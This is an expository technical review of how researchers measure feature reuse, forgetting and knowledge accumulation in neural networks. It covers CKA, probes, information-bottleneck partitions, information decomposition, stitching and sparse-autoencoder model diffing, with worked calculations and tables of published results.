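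A small benefit from pretraining doesn't rule out reuse either. With more than 200,000 X-rays to learn from, a network that starts from random weights may develop features as good as those learned from ImageNet. A pretrained network could then keep its old features and score no higher. Comparing the two networks' accuracy measures how much the pretrained weights helped, which depends on both what the pretrained network reused and what the other network could learn without those weights.

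### Pictures of neurons before and after fine-tuning

Some early evidence about which features networks reuse came from pictures of what each channel responds to. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. In *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier, on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 face photographs. They then made a picture for each channel by repeatedly adjusting an image in whatever way most increased the channel's activity.

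In the lowest layers, fine-tuning mostly changed the colours a channel responded to and left the pattern alone. In the middle layers, some channels that had detected parts of animal faces came to detect human facial features after only slight changes. In the higher layers, new face-like patterns appeared after training on only 100 to 600 images. The network therefore seems to have kept some detectors, adapted others and developed new ones.

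Szabó and colleagues argue that the network acquired the new patterns during fine-tuning, because pictures of the higher layers from before fine-tuning rarely looked similar. This shows that the patterns were new to those channels, but not necessarily to the layer. ImageNet includes human faces, although at a different scale, so the original network could have encoded them along a direction spread over many channels, which pictures of single channels would miss. Szabó and colleagues also caution that a picture may show only part of what a channel does, and that people easily see stories in ambiguous images. They published about 30,000 pictures so that readers could check for cherry-picking.

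### Centred kernel alignment

A similarity score uses all the neurons in a layer at once, so it doesn't matter how the network spreads a feature across them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed one such score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It is still one of the most widely used measures, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025).

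To compare a layer before and after a second task, researchers pass the same n inputs through both versions of the network. Let X be the table of activations before the task, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the table afterwards. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear form of CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. The formula can also be understood in terms of inputs. For each version of the network, take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs and list the results. CKA is the cosine between the two lists. It is 1 if the layer relates the inputs to each other in the same way before and after the task, and 0 if no neuron's old activity correlates with any neuron's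 new activity.

The score stays the same if training rotates the whole layer or multiplies all its activations by one number, but it changes if training stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because an index that ignores all such stretching can't distinguish between representations in some layers. They proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, such an index gives the same result for any two representations of full rank.

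Suppose the three-neuron layer from the first section, with A and B along its first two axes, receives four inputs. A's centred values are (1, 1, −1, −1) and B's are (1, −1, 1, −1). The second task adds a feature N along the third axis, with values (1, −1, −1, 1). These three lists are orthogonal and each has a squared length of 4, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 4² + 4² = 32, ‖XᵀX‖ = √32 and ‖YᵀY‖ = √48. CKA is therefore 32/√(32 × 48), or about 0.816. The next table compares this with other possible changes to the same layer.

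| Change to the layer | CKA |
|---|---|
| The whole layer rotates | 1 |
| N appears at 0.3 times the strength of A and B | 0.998 |
| N appears at the same strength as A and B | 0.816 |
| B fades to 0.414 times its old length, and nothing new appears | 0.816 |
| N replaces B | 0.5 |

New features lower CKA less in a layer that already encodes many. If a layer has k uncorrelated features of equal strength and gains m more of the same strength, the CKA between the layer before and after the change is √(k/(k + m)). Adding five features to a layer with 100 lowers CKA only to 0.976.

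Weak or rare features affect the score even less, because the denominator squares each feature's variance. A feature that takes the value 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a variance of about 0.01, a hundredth of A's. Adding it to A and B would leave the score above 0.9999. Kornblith and colleagues note that distances between inputs depend mainly on the directions in which activations vary most. Superposition works best for rarely active features, which are the ones that CKA is most likely to miss. The score also depends on the inputs, so a new feature that responds only to letters has no effect on a score measured on digits.

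A low score shows that something changed but not what. In the example, adding N gives exactly the same score as fading B, even though adding N adds information and fading B only weakens an old feature.

The number of inputs also affects the score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the usual estimator inflates scores for small samples, and that an unbiased version removes the inflation. By a rough calculation, if X and Y both contain pure noise, with p neurons and n inputs, the usual score is about p/(n + p). Two unrelated layers of 500 neurons would therefore score about 0.5 on 500 inputs and about 0.05 on 10,000. Other variants emphasise local structure. *RL's Razor* (2025), a study of forgetting under reinforcement learning, defines one that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both representations. The result is still a single number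 that doesn't identify any feature.

### Which layers change

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used CKA to find where in a network forgetting occurs. They split a ten-class set of small photographs into two tasks of five classes each, and trained three kinds of convolutional network on one task and then the other. In all three, the lower layers, nearest the input, stayed similar during the second task, while the higher layers changed substantially. The pattern was the same when the two tasks shared broad categories but used different kinds of object within them.

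They checked this result by freezing the lowest few layers during the second task. This hardly affected accuracy on that task, so the old low-level features were good enough for it. This is better evidence of reuse than a high CKA score, because a frozen layer cannot gain features. But Alain and Bengio's result with an untrained network shows that even random layers can make images easier to classify. A comparison with layers frozen at random values would show how much the first task's training contributed.

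After training networks on the second task, Ramasesh and colleagues also reset some layers to their weights from before that task. Resetting the highest layers recovered much more of the lost accuracy on the first task than resetting the lowest ones, so changes in the higher layers had caused most of the loss.

Elastic weight consolidation and replay both reduced forgetting and made the higher layers change less. But Ramasesh and colleagues give an example of another method, weight orthogonalisation, that can prevent forgetting while the higher layers change by arbitrarily large amounts. So a low CKA score is not by itself evidence of forgetting.

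Neyshabur and colleagues' scores for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays show the same trend with depth.

| Networks compared | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and original pretrained | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Two fine-tuned from the same weights | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Fine-tuned and trained from random weights | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
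| Two trained from random weights | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that the two fine-tuned networks reused the same features. Their similarity scores support this for the early layers, but reuse probably doesn't fully explain why the networks were similar. At every depth, the two fine-tuned networks resembled each other more than a fine-tuned network resembled the original network, which suggests that they had also changed in similar ways. In the last block, the fine-tuned network was slightly less similar to the original network than to one trained on the X-rays from random weights.

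The scores near zero are also puzzling, because Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random weights. That would be difficult if such layers always scored this low. Differences in how studies compute CKA may explain the discrepancy, so comparing scores within a study is safer than comparing them between studies.

### Separating forgetting from accumulation

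Unlike CKA, a probe can test for a particular kind of information. To study forgetting, researchers usually freeze the network after it has learned later tasks, then train a new output layer on data from an earlier task. If the new layer succeeds where the old one fails, the problem is in the old output layer. In 2022, Davari and colleagues found that probes could recover much of the lost accuracy, and concluded that the representations had often lost very little information about earlier tasks.

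Ramasesh and colleagues describe an extreme case, a simple model in which all the features stay fixed during the second task and only a shared output layer learns. The outputs for old inputs can still change, because each correction for a new input also affects any old input with similar features. CKA would be exactly 1 and a new probe could recover the old task, even if the network's own accuracy on that task had collapsed.

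But a high probe score after later training doesn't show that the network retained what the old task taught it. The probe might have done almost as well before the network learned that task. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, therefore measured forgetting relative to what the network had gained:

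relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy later) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

Suppose that probe accuracy on a five-class task is 70% before the network learns the task, 85% just after and 72% later, while the accuracy of the network's own output goes from 20%, which is chance, to 85% and then down to 25%. Probe accuracy has lost 13 of the 15 percentage points it gained (87%), and output accuracy has lost 60 of 65 (92%). Relative to the gains, forgetting is similar by both measures, although output accuracy fell by many more percentage points.

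Hess and colleagues found this pattern in networks that learned 19 tasks in sequence, each with five classes of photograph. For all but the first few tasks, the probes lost nearly all the accuracy that training on the task had added. For the first few, relative forgetting was clearly lower in the probes than in the networks' outputs.

To explain the exception, they trained another network on the same sequence with one task left out, and repeated this for each of the first nine tasks. Immediately after a task, probes on the network that had learned it did 11.9 to 23.4 percentage points better than probes on the network that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the difference was only 0.1 to 2.3 points, with standard errors of up to 1.5 points. Training on the other tasks alone therefore produced almost everything the probes could still detect about an early task.

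If a probe finds an early feature at the end of the sequence, the network may have kept the feature intact because later tasks needed it, or it may have lost the feature and learned it again. The probe would give the same result in both cases, which complicates any claim about reuse.

Probes can also measure how useful a representation is for tasks the network was not trained on, which Hess and colleagues call knowledge accumulation. Zhang, Dou and Wu (2022) had used a similar test in *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning*. After each task, they fine-tuned a copy of the network on a small sample from an unseen task and measured its accuracy. This accuracy kept improving as the network learned more tasks, but more slowly than in a network trained on all the tasks together. Replay and elastic weight consolidation improved performance on old tasks but had little effect on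 unseen ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learning a good representation and avoiding catastrophic forgetting are largely separate problems.

Hess and colleagues disagree with this conclusion. A rising curve shows only that the network gained more useful features than it lost. Zhang and colleagues' own experiment with artificial tasks shows that a network can lose features while the curve rises. Their tasks alternated between two known sets of linear features, and they tracked how closely the best-matching first-layer neurons aligned with one of the sets. The alignment improved during tasks that used that set, worsened during the other tasks, and levelled off at around 0.8. Performance on unseen tasks improved over the same sequence, but fell short of that of a network trained on all the tasks together.

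To measure the effect of these losses on networks trained on real images, Hess and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every task and trained a probe on the copies' combined representations. This ensemble learned each task exactly as the ordinary network did but could not forget. Excluding the first task's contribution, probe accuracy on an unseen task improved by 27.4% with the ensemble and by only 9.3% with the ordinary network. Relative to a network with random weights, the gains were 36.5 and 24.9 percentage points. The ensemble's much larger representation might have given the probe an advantage, but the conclusion held when Hess and colleagues reduced its size. Comparing the ordinary network with the ensemble isolates forgetting better than comparing it with a jointly trained network, because joint training also teaches a network to distinguish classes from different tasks.

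However, preventing forgetting does not guarantee that a network accumulates features useful for new tasks. The PackNet method gives each task its own set of weights and forgets nothing, but it gained only 19.5 points on the unseen task, less than ordinary training did. Hess and colleagues suggest that its features were too specific to their own tasks to help with others.

### Lost information and unread information

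The accuracy of a language model's own answers can differ greatly from that of a probe. In *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained language models to identify the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, such as a person and their city of birth. The models learned 40 relations in eight successive tasks. In a single run with ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B answered 97.5% of the first task's questions correctly after learning that task, but none after learning the second.

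Kim and Choi's method stores a compressed record of the input directions that each group of weights used in earlier tasks, and limits how far those weights can move in these directions. They tested it by disrupting this protection in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, while it learned the fifth task. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by 80 to 82 percentage points, but new probes on the final layer could still separate the earlier classes nearly as well as in the protected model, so the information was still there. A probe trained on the protected model failed on the disrupted ones because the information was no longer in a form that the old readout could use.

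In another comparison, they protected only the output layer throughout the sequence. Final accuracy over all eight tasks was 12.1%, compared with 71.6% for the fully protected model. Yet after the fifth task, a new probe read the earlier tasks slightly more accurately from the partly protected model's representation (85.5%) than from the fully protected model's (83.3%), with one run each.

Kim and Choi located the fault by swapping output layers between models. When they protected everything except the output layer, the model scored 23.8% on the earlier tasks. Giving it the fully protected model's output layer raised this to 61.8%, still well below the fully protected model's 80.4%. The output layer therefore explained only part of the loss, and the representation had also shifted. Even so, correcting the final layer's activations along a single direction closed 95% of the gap between the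 model's own readout and a new probe.

Psychologists who study memory have long distinguished between available and accessible information. A person who cannot recall a word may still recognise it when given a hint, so the memory was available but not accessible. A probe tests availability, because it is trained on labelled examples of the old task and can use any direction in the network's activations, whereas the network can use only its existing readout.

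Probe accuracy needs a baseline even when it is used only to show what information is available. Kim and Choi trained the same kind of probe on a model whose layers, apart from the output, they had frozen after the first task. Averaged over the earlier tasks, it scored 75.4%, compared with 77.2% for the model that had kept learning. The frozen model had never adjusted its features to the tasks after the first, so a probe could identify most of those classes using only features from pretraining and the first task. The score of 77.2% is therefore little evidence of how much the other model retained from those later tasks. Probing the pretrained model before any of the tasks would show how much the first task had added. The probes need the same training examples in every model, because otherwise a difference in scores might come from the probes themselves.

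None of these baselines shows whether a new task uses an old feature. Some of Kim and Choi's relations are near-duplicates, such as a person's city of residence and city of death. After learning the later relation, a model may start giving that relation's answer to questions about the earlier one. A probe might still detect the earlier relation in the model's activations, but the model could be recognising the later relation through the same feature or through a different one nearby. To find out, researchers would have to remove the earlier feature and check whether the model could still recognise the later relation.

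## How much of what a new task needs had earlier tasks already used?

A linear probe may find an old feature in a network that does not use it for the new task. He and Toyoizumi (2021), in *Progressive Interpretation Synthesis*, avoided this problem by designing a network that stores the information used by each earlier task in its own partition, and everything else about the input in a remainder. When the network learned a new task, they measured how much information it took from each partition and from the remainder.

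### What a task requires, in nats

The uncertainty about a label Z before seeing any evidence is its entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z)

The sum runs over the label's possible values. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The mutual information between a representation Y and the label is the average amount by which knowing Y reduces this uncertainty:

I(Y; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | Y)

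It is zero if Y and Z are independent, and it can't exceed H(Z).

In He and Toyoizumi's main experiment, the network must find objects of a given kind, such as small yellow ones. Objects come in eight colours, two materials, two sizes and three shapes. To find yellow objects, the network has only to distinguish yellow from other colours. One in eight objects is yellow, so the entropy of this distinction is (1/8) ln 8 + (7/8) ln(8/7) = 0.260 + 0.117 = 0.377 nat. Identifying the exact colour would take ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The same calculation gives the other theoretical requirements.

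| Question about an object | Share of objects | Information required (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Is it metal? Is it small? | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| Is it a cube? | 1/3 | 0.637 |
| Is it a large sphere? | 1/6 | 0.451 |
| Is it yellow? | 1/8 | 0.377 |

Identifying a large sphere requires less information than identifying a cube because the remainder holds both size and shape. The network can combine the two and pass on only whether the object is a large sphere, which it usually isn't. For a small yellow object, colour and size come from different partitions, so the network has to pass on both whether the object is yellow and whether it is small, which takes 0.377 + 0.693 = 1.07 nats. Only one object in sixteen is both small and yellow, so the final answer has an entropy of just 0.234 nat. He and Toyoizumi's figures therefore measure the information the network takes from each partition, which can be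 much more than the information in the answer.

### The information bottleneck

A layer usually holds more information about the input than its task requires, so counting everything in it would overstate what the task uses. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000, removes the excess. It looks for a representation Y of the input X that maximises

I(Y; Z) − γ I(Y; X)

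The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalizes all information about the input, useful or not, with a weight γ between 0 and 1. The encoder adds random noise to Y because otherwise a continuous activation could store unlimited detail in its decimal places.

Both quantities are hard to compute for images, so He and Toyoizumi minimised a substitute, the variational information bottleneck:

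L = Q(Z | Y) + γ KL(Y)

Here Q is the prediction error, the average of −ln of the probability that a decoder assigns to the correct label. KL(Y) is the average distance (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the noisy code for each input and a reference distribution that is the same for every input. A code that ignores the input can match the reference exactly, making KL(Y) zero. KL(Y) is never smaller than I(Y; X), so reducing KL(Y) limits how much information about the input the code can contain.

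### Four steps for each new task

Suppose that the network has learned n tasks and has a partition for each, Y₁ to Yₙ. The loop then runs as follows.

1. The network builds the remainder, R. The encoders for the old tasks stay frozen while a further encoder learns whatever else a decoder needs to reconstruct the input. After a single task, the loss is L = Q(X | Y₁, R) + γ KL(R).

2. The network learns the new task from the partitions alone. A small encoder reads each partition and passes on a compressed part of it, S₁ to Sₙ from the old partitions and S_R from the remainder. The loss is L = Q(Z | S₁, …, Sₙ, S_R) + γ/(n + 1) × [KL(S₁) + … + KL(Sₙ) + KL(S_R)].

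3. The researchers measure the mutual information between each compressed part and the partition it came from. He and Toyoizumi call the resulting list of numbers meta-information.

4. The part taken from the remainder, S_R, becomes the new task's own partition, and another round of reconstruction training removes its contents from the remainder.

The first loss keeps old information out of the remainder, R. If Y₁ already records which of eight colours an object has, copying the colour into R would add at least 2.08γ to the loss without improving the reconstruction. If two partitions held the same information, the network could use either copy, and the measurements would be arbitrary.

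Information that the network takes from the remainder is newly used but not newly encoded, in the first section's terms, because the remainder already contained it before the new task began.

### Digits and ink

He and Toyoizumi first used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network learned to recognise the digits with 98.15% accuracy and then built a remainder. Varying the units of the remainder changed how a reconstructed digit looked but not which digit it was. When γ was above 0.0005, a network trained to predict the digit from the remainder could extract less than 0.1 nat of information about it, out of the ln 10, or 2.30 nats, needed to identify it fully. He and Toyoizumi used a slightly lower γ of 0.0004 in the digit experiments, so the remainder may have contained a little more information about the digit.

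The second task was either to tell odd digits from even ones or to predict the total amount of ink. Parity depends only on the digit, and for that task the network took 0.702 nat from the digit partition, close to the theoretical requirement of 0.693, and 0.002 from the remainder. For the ink task, it took 1.498 nats from the digit partition and 2.045 from the remainder. It used the digit because some digits contain more ink on average, and its compressed code ordered them correctly from 0, with the most ink, to 1, with the least. It also needed the remainder because thickness and size vary within each digit.

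After the ink task, the network rebuilt the remainder. Before the rebuild, the correlations between its five most informative units and the ink code were as high as 0.492. Afterwards, four were at most 0.03 and the fifth was 0.194, so the split had removed most, but not all, of the ink information from these units.

He and Toyoizumi tested this more systematically with 16 versions of the second task, varying how finely the network had to distinguish digits and amounts of ink. The information taken from the digit partition closely matched the theoretical requirement in every version. The information taken from the remainder rose with the requirement but exceeded it, and they attribute the excess to the imperfect variational bottleneck.

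Continuing to train the remainder on reconstruction while the network learned the second task could reduce the excess. The first version of the remainder is a compressed summary made before the later tasks are known, so it may lack detail they need. Retraining can recover that detail and improves accuracy, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because some of the information taken from the remainder may have entered it during the new task.

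### Finding an object in four pictures

The larger test used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. He and Toyoizumi first trained the network to report each object's position, colour and material, and left size and shape for the remainder. The network then had to choose which of four pictures contained a particular kind of object. It received no written question and had to work out the target from many examples of correct choices. The table gives averages over five runs in nats per object, with the theoretical values in brackets.

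| Target | Taken from earlier partitions | Taken from the remainder | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green metal | colour 0.345 (0.377), material 0.686 (0.693) | below 0.001 (0) | 99.3% |
| Rubber on the left | position 0.56 (0.52), material 0.688 (0.693) | 0.01 (0) | 97.0% |
| Small yellow | colour 0.343 (0.377) | 0.70 (0.693) | 99.2% |
| Red cube | colour 0.381 (0.377) | 0.89 (0.637) | 95.8% |
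| Cylinder on the right | position 0.59 (0.51) | 0.88 (0.637) | 94.8% |
| Large sphere | below 0.001 (0) | 0.31 (0.451) | 99.4% |

The network used information from the correct partitions in every case, and almost none from irrelevant ones. For example, to find small yellow objects, it used 0.343 nat from the colour partition and 0.70 nat from the remainder. The amounts are less reliable than the choice of partition. For the red cube and the cylinder, the network used about 40% more information from the remainder than it should have needed, and these were also its least accurate tasks.

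He and Toyoizumi examined a failed search for a red cube. The network identified red objects reliably but missed one cube and mistook a cylinder for a cube. Some of the autoencoder's reconstructions also looked like mixtures of the two shapes, so they suspect that the bottleneck discarded some of the information that distinguishes them. This loss may also explain the excess, if the network had to combine several weak clues to an object's shape and each clue brought in some irrelevant information.

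For the large sphere, the network took less information than the theoretical minimum and was still right 99.4% of the time, possibly because of how the pictures were chosen. The minimum is calculated as if one object in six is a large sphere, in which case about two-thirds of randomly chosen pictures with six objects would contain one. But only one picture in each set of four contained the target. If only a quarter of pictures contain a large sphere, then roughly one object in sixteen is a large sphere, and the requirement falls to about 0.23 nat. If He and Toyoizumi measured the information over the multiple-choice pictures, the network's 0.31 nat is slightly more than the requirement. The same effect, on a smaller scale, would explain why the network took a little less than 0.377 nat to find green and yellow objects.

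He and Toyoizumi also asked for objects that were green or metal but not both. Colour alone doesn't help to predict the answer. Material alone does, because seven objects in eight are not green, so a metal object is likely to be a target. They are therefore wrong to describe the answer as independent of each property taken alone. The network still took 0.388 nat from the colour partition, compared with 0.575 from the material partition. The method can therefore detect that a task uses an old partition even when that partition is informative only in combination with another.

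### Did the remainder supply the right concept?

The network took 0.70 nat from the remainder, which is close to what size requires, but this doesn't show that the information was about size. He and Toyoizumi therefore calculated the mutual information between the part it took and the true labels, and compared the results with the values expected by chance.

| Property | Information shared with the true label | 90th percentile of chance | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
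|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.662 | 0.368 | 0.495 | 0.637 |
| Cube | 0.432 | 0.332 | 0.449 | 0.583 |
| Cylinder | 0.408 | 0.332 | 0.449 | 0.583 |

They conclude that all three exceed the chance level, but only size passes the 99th percentile. Cube and cylinder pass only the 90th, so the evidence that the network had found either shape is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. This isn't strong evidence that the network hadn't found them either, because the thresholds are very high. At the 99th percentile, a chance match already shares 92% of the information in the size label.

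For small yellow objects, the size label accounts for 0.662 of the 0.70 nat taken from the remainder, or about 95%. For red cubes, the cube label accounts for 0.432 of 0.89 nat, less than half. The rest of the 0.89 nat may concern other properties of the object or details of its appearance. The new partition certainly contains some information about shape, but calling it "cube" would be misleading.

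He and Toyoizumi had another reason to call the other partition "size". After the network had learned to find small yellow objects, they separated this new partition from the rest and changed its value while reconstructing pictures. Small objects became large and large ones small, but the objects otherwise stayed the same. The network had learned only to choose pictures, without ever receiving a size label, and its colour partition could already identify yellow objects.

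### The cost of separating information

To test whether separation was necessary, He and Toyoizumi replaced the remainder with the code of an ordinary autoencoder, which contained colour, material and position as well as everything else. The network still chose the correct picture at least 98.2% of the time. But it took between 0.19 and 0.33 nat from the autoencoder and less than 0.001 nat from each earlier partition, so by this measure the tasks reused essentially nothing.

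For small yellow objects, the network took 0.193 nat, much closer to the 0.234 nat in the final answer than to the 1.07 nats it needed when colour and size were separate. With all the properties in one place, it could combine them first and pass on little more than the answer. Reuse in the original experiment therefore depended on the network having no other source of colour. An ordinary network may well hold several copies of the same information, so there may be no single correct account of where a task gets it.

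Separation also reduced accuracy. The network found red cubes 99.3% of the time with the ordinary autoencoder and 95.8% with the separated remainder. In the reconstruction step, raising γ removed more of the old information from the remainder, but also some information about size and shape. In the multiple-choice step, setting γ to zero let the network use information from partitions it didn't need, while values above 0.5 sharply reduced accuracy. The measurements for small yellow objects were satisfactory for γ between 0.01 and 0.2. He and Toyoizumi could check these measurements because they knew what the task required, which nobody knows for most real tasks.

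### Why the method cannot diagnose an ordinary network

The main limit is that He and Toyoizumi had to build the partitions into the network, so their method cannot be applied afterwards to a network whose layers never kept the tasks apart. They contrast it with methods for interpreting networks that are already trained. They also froze each encoder after its task, so a later task could not rotate, fade or overwrite old features the way ordinary fine-tuning can. The method therefore shows what a new task takes from fixed representations.

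An ordinary classifier is trained to predict labels, so it may discard any information about its input that the labels don't require. *InfoCL* (2023) found signs of this in text classifiers. Compared with a model trained on all the tasks together, models trained with three continual-learning methods preserved less information about the first task's inputs, and their final representations contained less information about the full set of labels. A later task may therefore need information that an ordinary network has already lost. He and Toyoizumi's network avoids much of this loss by learning to reconstruct its input.

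In an ordinary network, training on a new task can also change the representations that researchers use to measure reuse, a problem that freezing the encoders hides. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) found that, in a small autoencoder, training only the other outputs could weaken a feature's contribution, even though the loss did not include that feature's own output. More flexible predictors could still detect some information about the feature after its output had become inactive.

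Even in a network built for the purpose, the results depend on the order of the tasks. If the network learned to recognise red cubes, red spheres and red cylinders first, it could recognise red objects by combining those three partitions. If it learned to recognise red objects first, the "red" partition would already exist and would help with the later tasks. Neither order is more correct, so a measured amount of reuse reflects the network's training history as well as the task.

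The method also assumes that the world divides into independent properties and that the statistics of the inputs stay the same. He and Toyoizumi give the example of every ball in a collection suddenly becoming red. Colour and shape would then be partly redundant, and the network could use either to find a ball. They acknowledge that few data sets contain a suitable sequence of related tasks.

### Comparing trained networks

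More recent studies compare two networks without building partitions into either. Some use partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010. It divides the information that two representations contain about a label into the part unique to each, the redundant part found in both, and the synergistic part available only from the two together. If the representations come from the same layer before and after fine-tuning, the part unique to the first would correspond roughly to what training removed, the part unique to the second to what it added, and the redundant part to what it kept.

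Dissanayake, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition*, used the decomposition to compare a teacher network with a student that learns to imitate it. They explain why measuring only how much one representation adds to the other would be a mistake. Suppose that the label and the student's representation are independent coin flips, and the teacher's representation records only whether the two flips differ. Neither representation alone helps predict the label, but together they determine it exactly. Conditional mutual information would attribute all the missing information to the teacher, whereas the decomposition counts it as synergy.

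The usual equations don't determine the size of each part, so researchers have to add a definition of at least one part. They have proposed several definitions, and the results depend partly on which one they choose.

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) uses the decomposition to measure what remains in a language model after training meant to make it forget certain data. The label is whether a text belonged to that data. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the remaining shared information ranged from 0.41 bit after gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training, to 0.08 bit after RMU, the most effective of the five methods. A model retrained without the data had 0.002 bit, close to the expected zero.

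The amounts removed are harder to trust. Every method started from the same model, so the information removed and the information remaining should add up to the same total for each. But they add up to 0.63 bit for gradient ascent and 0.89 bit for RMU, so estimation error could be as large as some of the differences between methods.

Goel and colleagues estimate the shared information by training a linear classifier on each version of the model and requiring the two to agree. This gives a lower bound, so a high value is good evidence that information survived, but a low one could mean the classifiers missed it. They also found that models with more remaining information were more vulnerable to attacks that restored the forgotten material, including a little further fine-tuning. Across three model families, the correlation between remaining information and the success of the fine-tuning attack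 ranged from 0.60 to 0.71. Leftover information may therefore affect later training, although the correlation doesn't show that the attacks relied on it.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, give a way to test whether an old layer already contained what a new task needs. They study stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained map. They prove that the resulting increase in prediction loss measures the usable information that the second network's layer provides beyond the first's, for a given type of map and a fixed set of later layers.

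This test could be applied to fine-tuning by stitching the old layer into the fine-tuned network through a trained map. Suppose the loss on the new task is 0.30 nat for the fine-tuned network and 0.42 for the stitched one. The fine-tuned layer would then provide information worth 0.12 nat that the map couldn't extract from the old layer. If the loss didn't increase, the old layer would already have held everything the new task needed, in a form the map could use. The result depends on the map, because a more powerful one might close the gap by computing the new feature itself. The test also doesn't show whether the network actually reused the old information, only whether it could have.

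Researchers have to intervene on a trained network to find out what it uses, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) uses such interventions to measure how much a network relies on each unit. The method considers many combinations of silenced units and estimates how likely each unit is to be active when the network performs the task successfully. A necessary unit is almost always active, and a harmful one is almost always silent. An irrelevant unit is equally likely to be active or silent, which gives it the highest possible entropy, 0.693 nats.

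Comparing these probabilities across two tasks could show whether both rely on the same units. But in superposition one unit can contribute to several features, so a unit necessary for both tasks may contribute to a different feature in each.

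## How can single features be compared before and after training?

The latents of a sparse autoencoder are meant to separate features that share a unit, so researchers use them for model diffing, which means comparing the internals of two related models to find what training changed. If one autoencoder is trained on the network before the new task and another afterwards, a later latent with no match in the earlier set is only weak evidence of a new feature, because even two autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starting points disagree about some latents. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which follows linguistic concepts through the pretraining of language models, argues that the latents of separately trained autoencoders cannot be compared directly.

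Researchers avoid the matching problem by keeping the old model's dictionary fixed, using it as the starting point for the new one, or training a single dictionary on both models.

### Applying the old dictionary to the new model

The first approach trains nothing after the original dictionary:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the old model, or download one that someone has published.
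2. Run the same inputs through the old and new models and record that layer's activations.
3. Pass both sets of activations through the same frozen encoder.
4. Subtract each latent's average activity in the old model from its average in the new one.

Single features can be compared by applying the same encoder to the model before and after training, then listing the latents that became more or less active. Any change in a latent's activity on the same input must then come from the model. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) used this procedure to look for changes in a vision-language model after fine-tuning on threat-related images. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applied a published dictionary for Gemma 3 1B to copies of the model fine-tuned on four different tasks.

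Every latent in this dictionary is old by definition, so the method can find an old feature that has become stronger, weaker or active on different inputs, but it can't label any feature as new. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as showing how a fine-tuned model uses existing abstractions in new contexts.

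A dictionary can miss or misrepresent features it lacks, as the three-neuron layer from the first section shows. Suppose the dictionary has one latent along A = (1, 0, 0) and one along B = (0, 1, 0), and each measures the activation's component in its own direction. If the new task adds N = (0, 0, 1), both latents stay at zero when N is active alone, and N appears only as a squared reconstruction error of 1. If the task adds D = (0.71, 0.71, 0), both latents have a value of 0.71 and there is almost no error, so D looks like two old features occurring together. If A turns 40° towards the third dimension, its latent's value falls to 0.77 and the squared error rises to 0.41, so A appears to have faded when it has only rotated.

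A rise in reconstruction error can suggest that the dictionary lacks a feature, but it doesn't identify which one. The missing feature may have existed before training if the original dictionary had no latent for it. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that dictionaries trained on a base model (the model before fine-tuning) largely transfer to the fine-tuned one. This suggests that most of the structure survives, but fine-tuning could still have added some rare features. If the dictionary lacks a feature of length 1 that is active on one input in a thousand, this adds only 0.001 to the average squared error.

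### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train the old dictionary further as the model changes. Each latent keeps its index, so they can compare its decoder vector before and after. A cosine similarity well below 1 between the two vectors means that the latent's direction has changed.

Training the old dictionary directly on the new model's response to new data would mix two causes. A dictionary that suddenly receives many conversations will probably devote more latents to conversation, even if the model hasn't changed. Bricken and colleagues therefore change the model and the data separately, which gives four combinations:

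| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | S | D |
| New model | M | F |

The method first trains a dictionary at S. It fine-tunes one copy at D and then F, and another at M and then F. For each latent, it records the cosine similarity between the vectors at D and F in the first copy, and between the vectors at M and F in the second.

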